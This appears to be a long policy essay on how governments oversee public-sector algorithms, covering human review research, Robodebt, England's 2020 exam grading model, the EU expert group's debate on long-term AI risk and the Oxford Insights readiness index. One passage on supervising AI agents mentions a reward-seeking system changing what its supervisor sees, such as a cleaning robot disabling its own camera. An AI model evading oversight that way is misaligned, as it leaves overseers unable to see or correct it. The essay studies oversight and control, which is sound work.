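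Two other experiments suggest that how well human oversight works depends on both the reviewer and the design. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. With an AI assistant that cited its sources, they were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took over a quarter less time. Unlike an explanation of how a model works, a citation lets the reader look up the document and check whether it supports the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but they also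 differ from the public in other ways.

The newer evidence supports Green's view that people are poor judges of when to trust an algorithm, but it gives less support to his suggestion that better design has little to offer. However, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

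### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Green also claims that oversight rules lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Officials can reassure the public that a person will catch any errors, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, but it let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it cannot change any.

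After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who had used it. So did the police chief, who blamed "a horrible investigation". The chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, though neither had chosen the system.

Green's claim about blame is better supported than his claim about adoption. These examples show leaders using human review as a defence, but not that governments would have rejected the systems without it. Green also does not compare agencies that have such rules with agencies that lack them.

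He proposes that governments replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before an agency could use an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to complete these steps:

1. Check that the use does not cross a "red line". Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became.
2. Consider how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate, is fair and predicts a valid measure of the outcome.
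3. If people are to oversee the algorithm, run experiments to see whether they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do it.
4. Publish the justification, with a plan for monitoring how staff use the algorithm, and obtain approval from the public or an elected body.

For the last step he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, while the algorithm could handle most of a decision that needs little discretion if it is trustworthy. In the cases between, people would keep deciding unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helped.

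The second step deals with specification failure directly. A hospital would have had to defend cost as a measure of illness before using the American health software. The Colorado trial shows that the third step is feasible but takes a lot of staff time. The state had to spare eight officials and six reviewers while it had a backlog of claims. Smaller agencies would probably have to share results, even though staff in one office may behave differently from staff in another.

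### Compared with what?

In an earlier report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese criticised arguments that dwell on the faults of algorithms. People forget things, get tired, give too much weight to the first number they hear, and have racial and gender biases. Groups add problems of their own, and it is often hard to say how they reached a decision. The real choice, Coglianese writes, is one of "digital algorithms versus human algorithms". Officials should therefore ask whether a system would improve on what they have now.

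The decisions agencies make now can be very bad. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 per cent of food stamp refusals are incorrect. A mediocre algorithm under poor supervision might still do better. Coglianese's argument therefore challenges Green's preference for human decisions in doubtful cases, because those decisions may not have passed any test either.

But it does not show that human oversight works. A caseworker who is too tired or biased to decide well alone will probably also check an algorithm badly. Green and Coglianese both start from human weakness but differ on who should have to prove their case. Scale gives Green some support, because one faulty system can repeat the same mistake across a whole state, while caseworkers make different mistakes from one another. Magesh and colleagues give the example of Michigan, which falsely accused more than 20,000 unemployment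 claimants of fraud using a model introduced in 2013.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm lacks some ability, add a person who has it, and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combination has problems that neither had alone, such as automation bias. The professors take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide.

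They want regulators to first decide what role the person should play. The roles they list include correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles have different requirements. An officer responsible for treating an applicant with respect needs time to talk, while one responsible for correcting errors needs independent information and the power to overrule the system. A rule that calls only for "a human in the loop" does not provide for that time, information or power.

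Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system of people and machines, including its technical design, staff behaviour and the surrounding organisation. They draw lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, much as the White House council and the Defense Innovation Board turned to safety engineering. Their approach is compatible with Green's proposal and fills a gap in it. An agency could learn from his experiments that its staff fail to catch errors, then use this kind of engineering to change the screen, the workload or the job. Green would add that redesigning a system cannot justify it if it should not exist in the first place.

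### One decision, or a system over time

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop similarly, because regulators usually think of it that way, but they call the definition misleading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise observes that the standard models of human oversight were designed for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and passes the result to a person.

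Controlling a system that acts over months is different from checking a single decision. Suppose a housing office uses an AI agent to handle repair requests. A caseworker reviewing one request checks whether the agent classified the leak correctly. The manager who controls the agent has to know whether it is still doing what the office wants across thousands of requests, and be able to correct or stop it.

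Some of Green's findings apply fully to the manager. Much of the research on automation bias studied people who monitor machines continuously, such as pilots in automated cockpits. Green also draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Organisations install a machine because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to supervise it. The conditions that seem to have helped in Allegheny County also matter here. The manager needs information that does not come from the agent, and people who know how to handle repairs without it.

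An employee who has an off switch but no clear authority to use it also risks being blamed unfairly, much like the Detroit detective.

The findings about individual overrides apply less well to off switches, limits on drift and random audits. A manager who cannot tell whether the agent was right to reject one request can still see that rejections have doubled in a week, without being better than the agent at classifying leaks. Green's evidence is therefore not a reason to give up on these safeguards, but it does not show that they work either, since he was studying something else. An agency would have to test them, perhaps by planting a fault in a trial system and timing how long staff take to notice it and switch the system off.

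Totals can also look steady when the target is wrong, so the housing office would need a separate check, such as visiting a random sample of homes to see whether the leaks have stopped.

A person supervising an agent may also approve 50 reasonable steps without noticing that together they lead to a bad outcome, a problem that barely arises with a single score. In the experiments with the clearest results, the advice did not depend on who was checking it. In Los Angeles the researchers had fixed every suggestion beforehand, and in Dane County a set formula produced the recommendations. A system that learns to earn a reward could change what its supervisor sees, like the cleaning robot that disables its own camera. People who struggle to judge ordinary mistakes in a fixed set of answers would probably do worse at supervising such a system.

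Green's institutional oversight would help here because it holds leaders accountable for deciding to use a system at all. But the public approves the system before it goes into service, and an agent that learns or receives updates may later behave differently. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm. For such an agent, they would also need to state in advance which changes or results would end the approval.

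## Whether leaving control risk out was reasonable at the time

Between 2016 and 2021, most officials who consulted AI guidance were running chatbots, fraud scores and tools for sorting applications, none of which was likely to escape human control. Even researchers who wanted governments to prepare for more autonomous systems conceded that few were in use. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) wrote that technical problems were still preventing widespread use of deep reinforcement learning.

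The documented harms came from biased data, plain errors and appeals that took years. Officials have limited time to read, so a chapter on superintelligence would have competed with advice on how to correct a wrong refusal. Readers who found the chapter fanciful might also have trusted the rest of the handbook less. The White House council had also argued that near-term measures would work for both kinds of risk.

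This is a good reason for leaving out superintelligence, but a weaker one for leaving out wrong goals and ways to stop a system, because very simple software can also have the wrong goals or be hard to stop. Two of the best-known public failures of the period, in Australia and England, did not involve machine learning.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began an automated search, which became known as Robodebt, for people it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme compared the income people had reported with their tax records. The New Daily (2023) describes it as an effort to save billions of dollars. The search went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

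The tax records gave income for a whole year, but a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The department estimated fortnightly earnings by "income averaging", which spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the department sends her a debt notice.

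Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

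Robodebt began as a specification failure. It used average income as a proxy for fortnightly income, which works poorly for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An official who asked whether the proxy was a fair translation of the scheme's purpose, as the Turing Institute handbook later advised, could have found the fault with simple arithmetic.

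But a bad proxy does not explain why the scheme lasted so long. The public was criticising it heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging alone to raise debts until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. If the real objective was to save money, the software served it quite well until the court ruled. In that case the conflict was between the government and the law, and specifying the program better would not have resolved it.

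Nobody lost control of Robodebt in the strict sense, since ministers could have stopped it on any day, but warnings did not lead to action. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down averaging in numerous individual cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries, yet the scheme continued. Weak appeal rights were only part of the problem, because even when people appealed and won, the department kept sending the same letters to others. A rule that obliged a named official to suspend the scheme after a certain number of lost appeals would have helped far more than stronger appeal rights. Such a rule is a control measure, even when the program it applies to does little more than simple arithmetic.

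### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools, the British government cancelled the summer exams. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to submit a grade for each student and to rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades. Ofqual (2020) explained the method in a factsheet for schools:

1. For each subject at each school, exam boards worked out what share of students had achieved each grade in previous years.
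2. They compared the earlier attainment of this year's students with that of their predecessors, and moved the predicted grades up or down accordingly.
3. They laid the school's ranking over the predicted grades and gave each student the grade at their position.

If the model predicts one A and four Bs for a history class, the student the teacher ranked second gets a B, even if her work is as good as an A student's elsewhere. If nobody in past years earned an A*, a brilliant student may be unable to get one.

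Ofqual had a reason to intervene, because its board heard in July that, on the data received by then, teachers' A-level grades were 12 per cent above the 2019 results (Ofqual minutes). Exam boards issued the adjusted A-level results on 13 August. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades and raised 2.26 per cent. The adjustment reduced the share of A and A* grades from 37.7 per cent to 27.6 per cent.

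Whether this was a specification failure depends on what the grades were for. Ofqual told schools that it wanted results to carry the "same currency" as those of other years (Ofqual letter), and by that measure the model succeeded. But a grade is also supposed to describe one student's work, and the school's past results are a proxy for that. They are a particularly bad proxy for a strong student at a school with a weak record.

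The designers knew that they were choosing between aims. The July minutes record that some of the people Ofqual consulted wanted more weight on teachers' grades, and that Ofqual still considered its model the fairest approach. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that, after a public outcry, the government gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. This helped the students but gave up the aim of holding grades down, because no one could finish below the teacher's grade and the share of top grades could not fall below 37.7 per cent. The term "specification failure" fits this case only if it includes knowingly choosing the wrong objective.

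A bias check would not have settled whether to approve the grading model. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reported adjustments of similar size across socio-economic groups. At A and A*, richer students' grades fell further below what their teachers had submitted, and at the lower grades the pattern reversed. An official could have read these figures, found no great disadvantage to poorer students overall, and approved a model that gave thousands of students the wrong grade.

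The government reversed course within days, whereas Robodebt went on for years. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning and could compare them, while Robodebt's victims opened their letters separately. England could also fall back on the grades teachers had already submitted.

These two cases considerably weaken the defence of the guidance. They support the claim that the urgent problems were error and unfair treatment, but officials could have prevented much of the harm by questioning the objective and deciding beforehand when to stop. Those are also the first things one would want from an agency in charge of a more capable system.

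### What a writer could have foreseen

Researchers had published the main ideas about loss of control by 2016, and some officials had read them. Writers also had reason to look ahead, because guidance stays in use longer than the systems it describes. Canada's Directive of 2019 was still in force in 2026, and the Turing Institute adapted parts of its 2019 handbook for a government department in 2024. Agencies also need years to train auditors, renegotiate contracts and learn which checks work, so an agency that waits until a risky system arrives will have to use whatever rules and people it has.

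In March 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues made the fullest case for early preparation. They wrote for researchers and policy practitioners about deep reinforcement learning, which combines learning from rewards with large neural networks. By then Facebook was using it to choose notifications, Google to cool data centres and J.P. Morgan to automate some of its trading. Whittlestone and colleagues asked what would happen if such systems spread to power grids, traffic and other public infrastructure.

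Whittlestone and colleagues began their argument about oversight with the number of decisions a system makes. A doctor can review a diagnosis because it is a single, identifiable decision. A system that manages a building's energy might make hundreds of small adjustments in a short time, too many for a person to review even afterwards. Designers could make the system shut down and alert someone when energy use passes a limit. Whittlestone and colleagues doubted that this would always be enough, and suggested that in some situations people should not deploy such systems until better oversight exists. They added that no existing ethics or governance proposal had dealt with systems that keep learning after deployment.

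Learning by trial and error is riskier for an energy system than for the office cleaning robot, because developers can't let the system learn by cutting off a hospital's electricity. They can train it in a simulation instead, but Whittlestone and colleagues noted that if companies can train systems privately and release them only when they work, the public and regulators will see fewer warning signs beforehand.

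They distinguished a system whose reward fails to capture its designers' intentions from one that does what its designers intended at other people's expense. Their example of the second is software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks, which may suit the company and still harm users. Robodebt is arguably another example. Asking designers whether a system meets its goals will not reveal such harm, so somebody has to ask the people affected.

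The paper is an argument about plausible uses, without experimental evidence, and it came too late to inform most of the guidance of the period. The technology also developed differently, as the agents that the Canadian government wrote about in 2026 carry out office tasks with software tools and do not run city infrastructure. But the point about oversight, which Amodei and colleagues had already made in 2016, applies to both kinds of system.

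### The dispute in the European expert group

Most guidance that omitted long-term risks did not record the reason. The guidance from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI is an exception, because the group's members argued about these risks and published a draft that recorded their disagreement.

In December 2018 the AI HLEG included a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns" in its draft ethics guidelines. In a note in bold type, the group called the passage highly controversial and asked the public for comments. It wrote that all current AI was domain-specific and needed trained people to specify its targets. It then gave three examples of what might come in the very distant future: artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group recommended spending resources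 on reducing the uncertainty, because the probability might be very low but the harm very high.

A footnote explained that a self-improving AI might lose its alignment with human values as it builds more powerful successors, even if its designers had put those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that its goals survive each round of changes. This is a much better explanation of misalignment than the one the OECD gave civil servants a year later.

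The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports that the draft received more than 500 comments. In the final version, published that April, the Commission's expert group kept a short paragraph saying that long-term concerns deserved regular assessment in view of "unknown unknowns", but removed the draft's account of how a system might lose alignment. In a new footnote, the group wrote that some people regarded general AI and superintelligence as examples of such concerns, and that many others thought them unrealistic.

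Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, publicly blamed industry for weakening the text. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, and only four philosophers. He called the guidelines "short-sighted" and listed general AI among the issues they left unsolved. He also complained that no "red lines", uses that Europe should ban entirely, had survived. Yet he thought the result was better than anything in China or the United States. Access Now, a campaign organisation with a member in the group, also criticised industry's outsized influence in *Algorithmic accountability*.

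The evidence for industry's influence is stronger on red lines than on long-term risks. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the task of drafting the red lines, and industry members pressed to have the term removed. But on long-term risks, the journalists say two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The article contains no reply from either, and it mentions the surviving footnote but not the paragraph. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, gives some independent support to Metzinger's account. He had helped Metzinger with text late in the process, and the group did not adopt it.

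If the journalists are right, at least some of the opposition came from scholars who had no commercial interest in the outcome and considered the scenarios unserious. That is a respectable reason for cutting a passage. The drafters had also made the passage easy to cut, because they listed misalignment alongside conscious machines and discussed it only in relation to self-improving general AI. A reader who thought machine consciousness absurd could reject all three examples together. If the drafters had begun with the boat-racing program, sceptics would have had to explain why a failure that had already been observed was unrealistic.

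The group kept more useful material elsewhere, including its questions about a stop button. It had also said, in the draft's section on oversight, that more autonomous systems need more extensive testing and stricter governance. An agency that followed this advice would have been better prepared than one that had only read about superintelligence.

### Attempts to join the two agendas

By then several researchers thought the quarrel itself was a mistake. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI in a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) responded by proposing a way to do this. Charlotte Stix had direct experience of the problem because she coordinated the European expert group while working on the paper.

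Stix and Maas propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do and leave aside their disagreement about why. The countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did this when they accepted a list of rights without a shared philosophy. Stix and Maas think the method suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon. Disinformation is one of their examples, because someone worried about the next election and someone worried about society's ability to handle advanced AI can both support measures against it.

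Stix and Maas also used the history of other technologies to argue that division is harmful. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in 2003, which became a caricature of the field and, in Stix and Maas's view, lost them a chance to promote responsible development. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. These cases are suggestive, but a few examples chosen to illustrate a point cannot show that unity caused the success.

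Stix and Maas raised several objections themselves. An agreement that avoids the reasons behind it may break down without warning when a new question arises. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on something vague, such as responsible AI, which neither settles their differences nor changes anything.

The last objection applies to much of the guidance from this period. Nearly everyone could support human oversight, whether they feared a biased benefits decision or a machine that resisted correction. Because they did not have to say what the overseer was for, few of them checked whether a person could do the job. Stix and Maas recommend tying any agreement to specific, actionable policies, which is the right remedy. A requirement to name the official who can suspend a system would have been specific enough.

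An agreement is also limited to measures both sides already want. Research on confining self-improving systems has no obvious use in a benefits office, so people who care only about present harms have no reason to fund it. Stix and Maas accept that some projects will matter to only one group. The two groups can use their method to put a stop procedure into a handbook, but not to decide how much a government should spend on preparing for general AI.

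### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The White House council thought human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, and the European draft placed self-improving AI in the very distant future. Writers who believed this could reasonably leave the subject to a later edition. However, officials needed advice on controlling autonomous systems well before anyone agreed that general AI had arrived. Canada's guide to AI agents appeared in May 2026, only seven years after its Directive took effect. Nobody in 2019 could have been sure of that timing, but the surveys that the council and the OECD cited showed wide uncertainty, and a rule meant to last a decade should have allowed for the earlier forecasts.

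The sides also differed over whether measures against bias help with control. Gabriel and Ghazavi treated unfair public algorithms as a form of misalignment, which suggests that such measures do help. They also thought AI posed some problems of its own, because systems with more freedom to act can find solutions that surprise their designers. Stix and Maas identified the underlying question as whether the failures of present systems are small-scale versions of later difficulties or tell us little about them.

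The record since 2022 supports the view that safeguards against ordinary errors also partly protect against loss of control. Canada's existing Directive covers many AI agents, but the government still had to write separate guidance on controlling them. Human review, which both sides favoured, has done poorly in tests even at catching ordinary errors. The measures most useful for both problems are checking the system's objective, measuring its results independently and having a tested way to stop it. Ofqual's figures on social groups illustrate that fairness statistics alone do not provide these safeguards. It was therefore reasonable for a buyer's handbook in 2019 to omit research on containment, but not these three measures, which officials already needed.

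If policymakers can attend to only a few problems, warnings about distant risks such as superintelligence may draw attention away from present ones such as wrongful debts. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt is a modest counterexample. It ran from August 2022 to July 2023, as existential risk was entering government documents elsewhere. It had a budget of about A$30 million and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, and its livestream drew more than 686,000 viewers. People evidently still cared about an old and very simple program, though nobody knows how much attention it would have received without the talk of existential risk.

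The White House research plan of May 2023 gives the worry more support, since it names existential risk and also lists specification gaming, which already happens, as a long-term risk. A writer in 2019 could have avoided this confusion by using the health software or Robodebt to explain wrong objectives, and mentioning general AI only as a case where the same mistake would be harder to correct.

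## How government readiness for AI was measured

In 2017 Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments on AI, began ranking governments by how ready they were to use it. Its Government AI Readiness Index reached an eighth edition in 2025. Readiness means a government's capacity to adopt AI and manage its risks, but whoever measures readiness decides what counts as capacity, and the early editions mostly measured the capacity to adopt AI.

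### The 2019 score

*Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019) measured how ready the governments of 194 countries and territories were to implement AI "in the delivery of public services to their citizens". It used 11 indicators in four clusters. The first edition covered only OECD members and used nine indicators.

| Cluster | Indicator | Source |
|---|---|---|
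| Governance | Data protection or privacy law | UN record of legislation |
| Governance | National AI strategy | Desk research |
| Infrastructure and data | Open government data | Open Data Index, 2016–17 |
| Infrastructure and data | Government buying of advanced technology | Survey of executives, 2016 |
| Infrastructure and data | Data and AI capability in government | UN e-government index, 2018 |
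| Skills and education | Digital skills of the population | Survey of executives, 2018 |
| Skills and education | Private-sector innovation | World Economic Forum index, 2018 |
| Skills and education | Number of AI start-ups | Crunchbase, a business database |
| Government and public services | Online public services | UN index, 2018 |
| Government and public services | Effectiveness of government | World Bank ratings, 2017 |
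| Government and public services | Importance of IT to the government's plans | Survey of executives, 2016 |

Miller and Stirling rescaled each indicator to run from zero to one and added the results, so the highest possible score was 11. They first took the logarithm of the number of start-ups, because the Crunchbase data are skewed towards the United States. On a logarithmic scale, a country with 10 start-ups scores about a third as much as a country with 1,000, instead of a hundredth as much.

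Because every indicator had the same weight, publishing an AI strategy could add as much to a country's score as running an effective government. Finland, which had published a strategy in 2017, came fifth with 8.772. With a zero for that indicator, it would have scored 7.772 and come 13th. The indicator recorded only whether a comprehensive strategy existed, so a government could earn the point without carrying any of it out.

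Countries also lost points for missing data, since Miller and Stirling did not estimate the missing values. China, which was not in the Open Data Index, came 20th with a score of 7.370. They thought it belonged at or near the top and attributed its low rank at least partly to missing data. But full marks for open data would have raised China's score only to 8.370, enough for 11th place. Unless China was missing other data too, the rest of the shortfall came from what they had chosen to measure.

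### Risk in the early editions

Only the two governance indicators, the privacy law and the AI strategy, had much to do with risk. Miller and Stirling took an AI strategy as a sign that a government was trying to deal with AI's challenges as well as benefit from it. They wrote that governments ideally need legal and ethical frameworks for the use of algorithms, but they did not test for such frameworks separately. None of the 11 indicators concerned a government's ability to monitor, correct or stop an AI system, or to respond when one caused harm.

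The ranking was therefore a poor guide to how a government would handle a failure. Flood (2019) reported the results on 21 May 2019 in *UK government claimed to be second most ready to exploit AI globally*. Australia was 11th, while its government was still using averaged income to raise Robodebt debts. The United Kingdom was second, a little over a year before it had to abandon its model for exam grades. Neither program is a direct test of readiness for AI, but a government that takes years to act on warnings about simple arithmetic is unlikely to act faster on warnings about a neural network, even if its online services are good.

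Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli's *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (2020) kept the same question but tripled the number of indicators to 33. That year Oxford Insights also published a sub-index on responsible use, with nine indicators under four criteria taken from the OECD's principles on AI: inclusivity, accountability, transparency and privacy.

The United States came first for readiness but 24th for responsible use, according to Global Government Forum's *USA tops AI readiness index* (2020). Informatics (2020), an Indian government magazine on information technology, named Britain, Singapore and Russia as other highly ranked countries that did badly on responsible use. The Nordic and Baltic countries did best on responsible use, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and US marked down on responsible AI*. Responsible use probably counted for little in the main score, since a country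 ranked 24th on it could still come first overall.

The academic article *Ready but irresponsible?* used the index to study the same gap. It applied fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome across countries. It concluded that readiness does not always come with accountability, even in some of the most advanced democracies.

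The sub-index was an improvement, but its criteria left out the OECD principle closest to control, that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. A government could score well on privacy and transparency and still have no way to switch off a faulty system. None of the 2019 indicators measured control. The larger sets used in 2020 and 2021 could have included an indicator that touched on monitoring, although neither the question behind the main ranking nor the sub-index's four criteria required one. The 2017 edition is even less likely to have included one, because it had no governance cluster.

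### A new question in 2025

The question about public services lasted until the 2024 edition, which had 40 indicators. UCLA's *Data Critique* explains that the publisher weighted the parts equally at every level. An indicator therefore counted for less if its dimension, the group it belonged to, contained more indicators. The infrastructure dimension drew on five sources, and the dimension for how well data represent the population drew on two. If each source supplied one indicator, each indicator in the smaller dimension counted two and a half times as much as each one in the larger.

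Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) replaced the question with a broader one: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They gave three reasons:

- Public services are only one way for people to benefit from AI. A government can also buy AI, develop it, or promote its use in fields such as education and health care.
- Good outcomes are not inevitable. As AI becomes more capable and more widely used, its harms grow in scale and severity, and governments have to reduce them.
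- Governments want broad recommendations on how to respond to AI, so the new question suits the way they use the index.

The second reason implies that a government can be good at adopting AI and bad at dealing with the consequences, as the 2020 sub-index had suggested.

The new edition covers 195 countries and has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions, grouped under six pillars. Averaging the six pillar scores does not give a country's total, so the pillars must have unequal weights. The weights in the table are inferred from the published scores and reproduce the totals of eight countries, including the United States, France, Brazil and Peru, to within about 0.01 of a point. The table uses them to calculate the score for the United Kingdom, which came third.

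| Pillar | Weight | UK score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 100.00 | 10.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 72.49 | 18.12 |
| Governance | 15% | 92.27 | 13.84 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 68.93 | 10.34 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 68.46 | 17.12 |
| Resilience | 10% | 83.30 | 8.33 |
| Total | 100% | | 77.75 |

The resilience pillar deals most directly with safety. Iida and colleagues define it as how well a government manages the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI, including "actively monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security". This goes well beyond the privacy law of 2019. But the pillar carries only a tenth of the total weight. Even with a resilience score of zero, the United States would still have come second, just behind France. Governance and resilience together carry the same weight as AI infrastructure,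 which covers computing power and data.

The definition also applies to the country as a whole. It covers whether a ministry studies threats from AI, but not whether a benefits office can correct or stop its own scoring model. A benefits office could therefore be badly prepared in a country with a high score.

Kenya ranks 68th in the world overall but 18th for resilience, ahead of Canada, which ranks 12th overall. Kenya may be better prepared for AI's risks than its overall rank suggests. But when Iida and colleagues discuss risk in sub-Saharan Africa, they mostly report on documents and memberships. In their strategies, thirteen countries in the region commit to monitoring risks, and only four include a detailed method for assessing them. Kenya is the region's only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A detailed method is better evidence than a general commitment,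 but neither shows that anyone has found and fixed a fault.

### Criticisms and the publisher's replies

Relying on published documents is a weakness that other measures try to avoid. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), sponsored by Google, starts from the observation that government strategies do not automatically have an effect in practice. For its AI measure, the OECD surveys governments and scores their answers, including on oversight bodies and transparency about algorithms. A survey can reveal work that a government has not published, but it depends on governments taking part and answering honestly. Germany and the United States did not take part in the 2025 survey.

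Outside observers can miss what a government does not disclose, and China is an example. In the 2025 edition, China scores 78 for AI infrastructure but only 49 for public sector adoption, below Rwanda and Zambia. Iida and colleagues acknowledge that China discloses little about its government's projects, and they write that the ranking probably understates its abilities. Miller and Stirling made much the same admission in 2019, and the problem remains despite several new methods since then.

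Rankings of this type also favour rich countries. Miller and Stirling conceded that their treatment of missing data tended to benefit stronger economies, which the datasets covered better. Isaac Rutenberg, who wrote the chapter on Africa in their report, added that standard measures such as patent applications were poorly suited to African innovation. Patents were part of one of the 11 indicators. Wealthy governments may well be better prepared, though, so their high rankings alone do not prove bias.

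In response, Miller and Stirling had regional experts write about what the numbers left out, such as Google's decision to open an AI research centre in Ghana. They also called for qualitative studies. In the *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2022), Oxford Insights' chief executive, Richard Stirling, promised interviews and case studies over the following year. Such work could reveal whether a department's staff know how to stop a system, but it does not change a country's rank, which is what newspapers report.

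A third criticism is that the ranking rewards adoption. In one pillar of the 2025 framework, governments earn credit for testing AI and expanding the projects that work. The pillar's description does not mention credit for withdrawing a failed project, which is also a sign of a capable government. Miller and Stirling recognised in 2019 that an index could encourage a global race for AI, but said this was not their purpose and warned that AI in public services could be "very dangerous" without due care for ethics and safety. Iida and colleagues add that governments can take different routes to readiness, such as voluntary rules instead of legislation, and that their measures also cover whether governments protect people's rights. These replies would be more convincing if resilience had a larger weight.

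Like Deloitte, the publisher has a commercial interest, because it benefits when governments want to improve. That does not mean it chose the weights to win clients. It is also more open about its limitations than Deloitte was.

Small differences in rank are not very reliable. Iida and colleagues' report replaced a December 2025 version that contained incorrect scores and rankings. The correction moved the Philippines from 49th to 43rd, South Korea from eighth to fifth and Taiwan from 26th to 31st. Cruz (2025) had reported the earlier ranks in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*. The corrected report still gives the Philippines' rise as seven places, although its new rank makes the rise 13. Two years earlier, Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) had also corrected *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* within two weeks, describing the corrections as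 minor.

Comparisons between years are even less reliable. Miller and Stirling declined to compare their 2019 results with those of 2017 because the scope and method had changed. The 2025 edition changed the question, pillars and number of indicators, yet Iida and colleagues report that China rose from 23rd to eighth and Spain from 31st to 13th. The new method may account for part of those rises.

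### Did governments act on it?

Iida and colleagues write that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use the index as a key benchmark, but they do not name a policy that resulted. The evidence that governments pay attention to the index is better. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's 60th place and its rise of 16 places, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*, though the corrected ranking puts Kazakhstan 58th. The Indian government magazine's article on the 2020 results is another example. However, a ministry may publicise a good result without having done anything to achieve it.

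The evidence therefore does not show that the scores influenced policy. A cabinet paper that gave a low score as the reason for writing an AI strategy, or a budget that set a target rank, would be good evidence that they did. Governments can try to improve their scores directly, because Oxford Insights invites them to submit evidence of their work for the next edition. A government that wanted a higher rank could submit a new strategy much sooner than it could train staff to notice when a system goes wrong.

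## Government guidance since 2022

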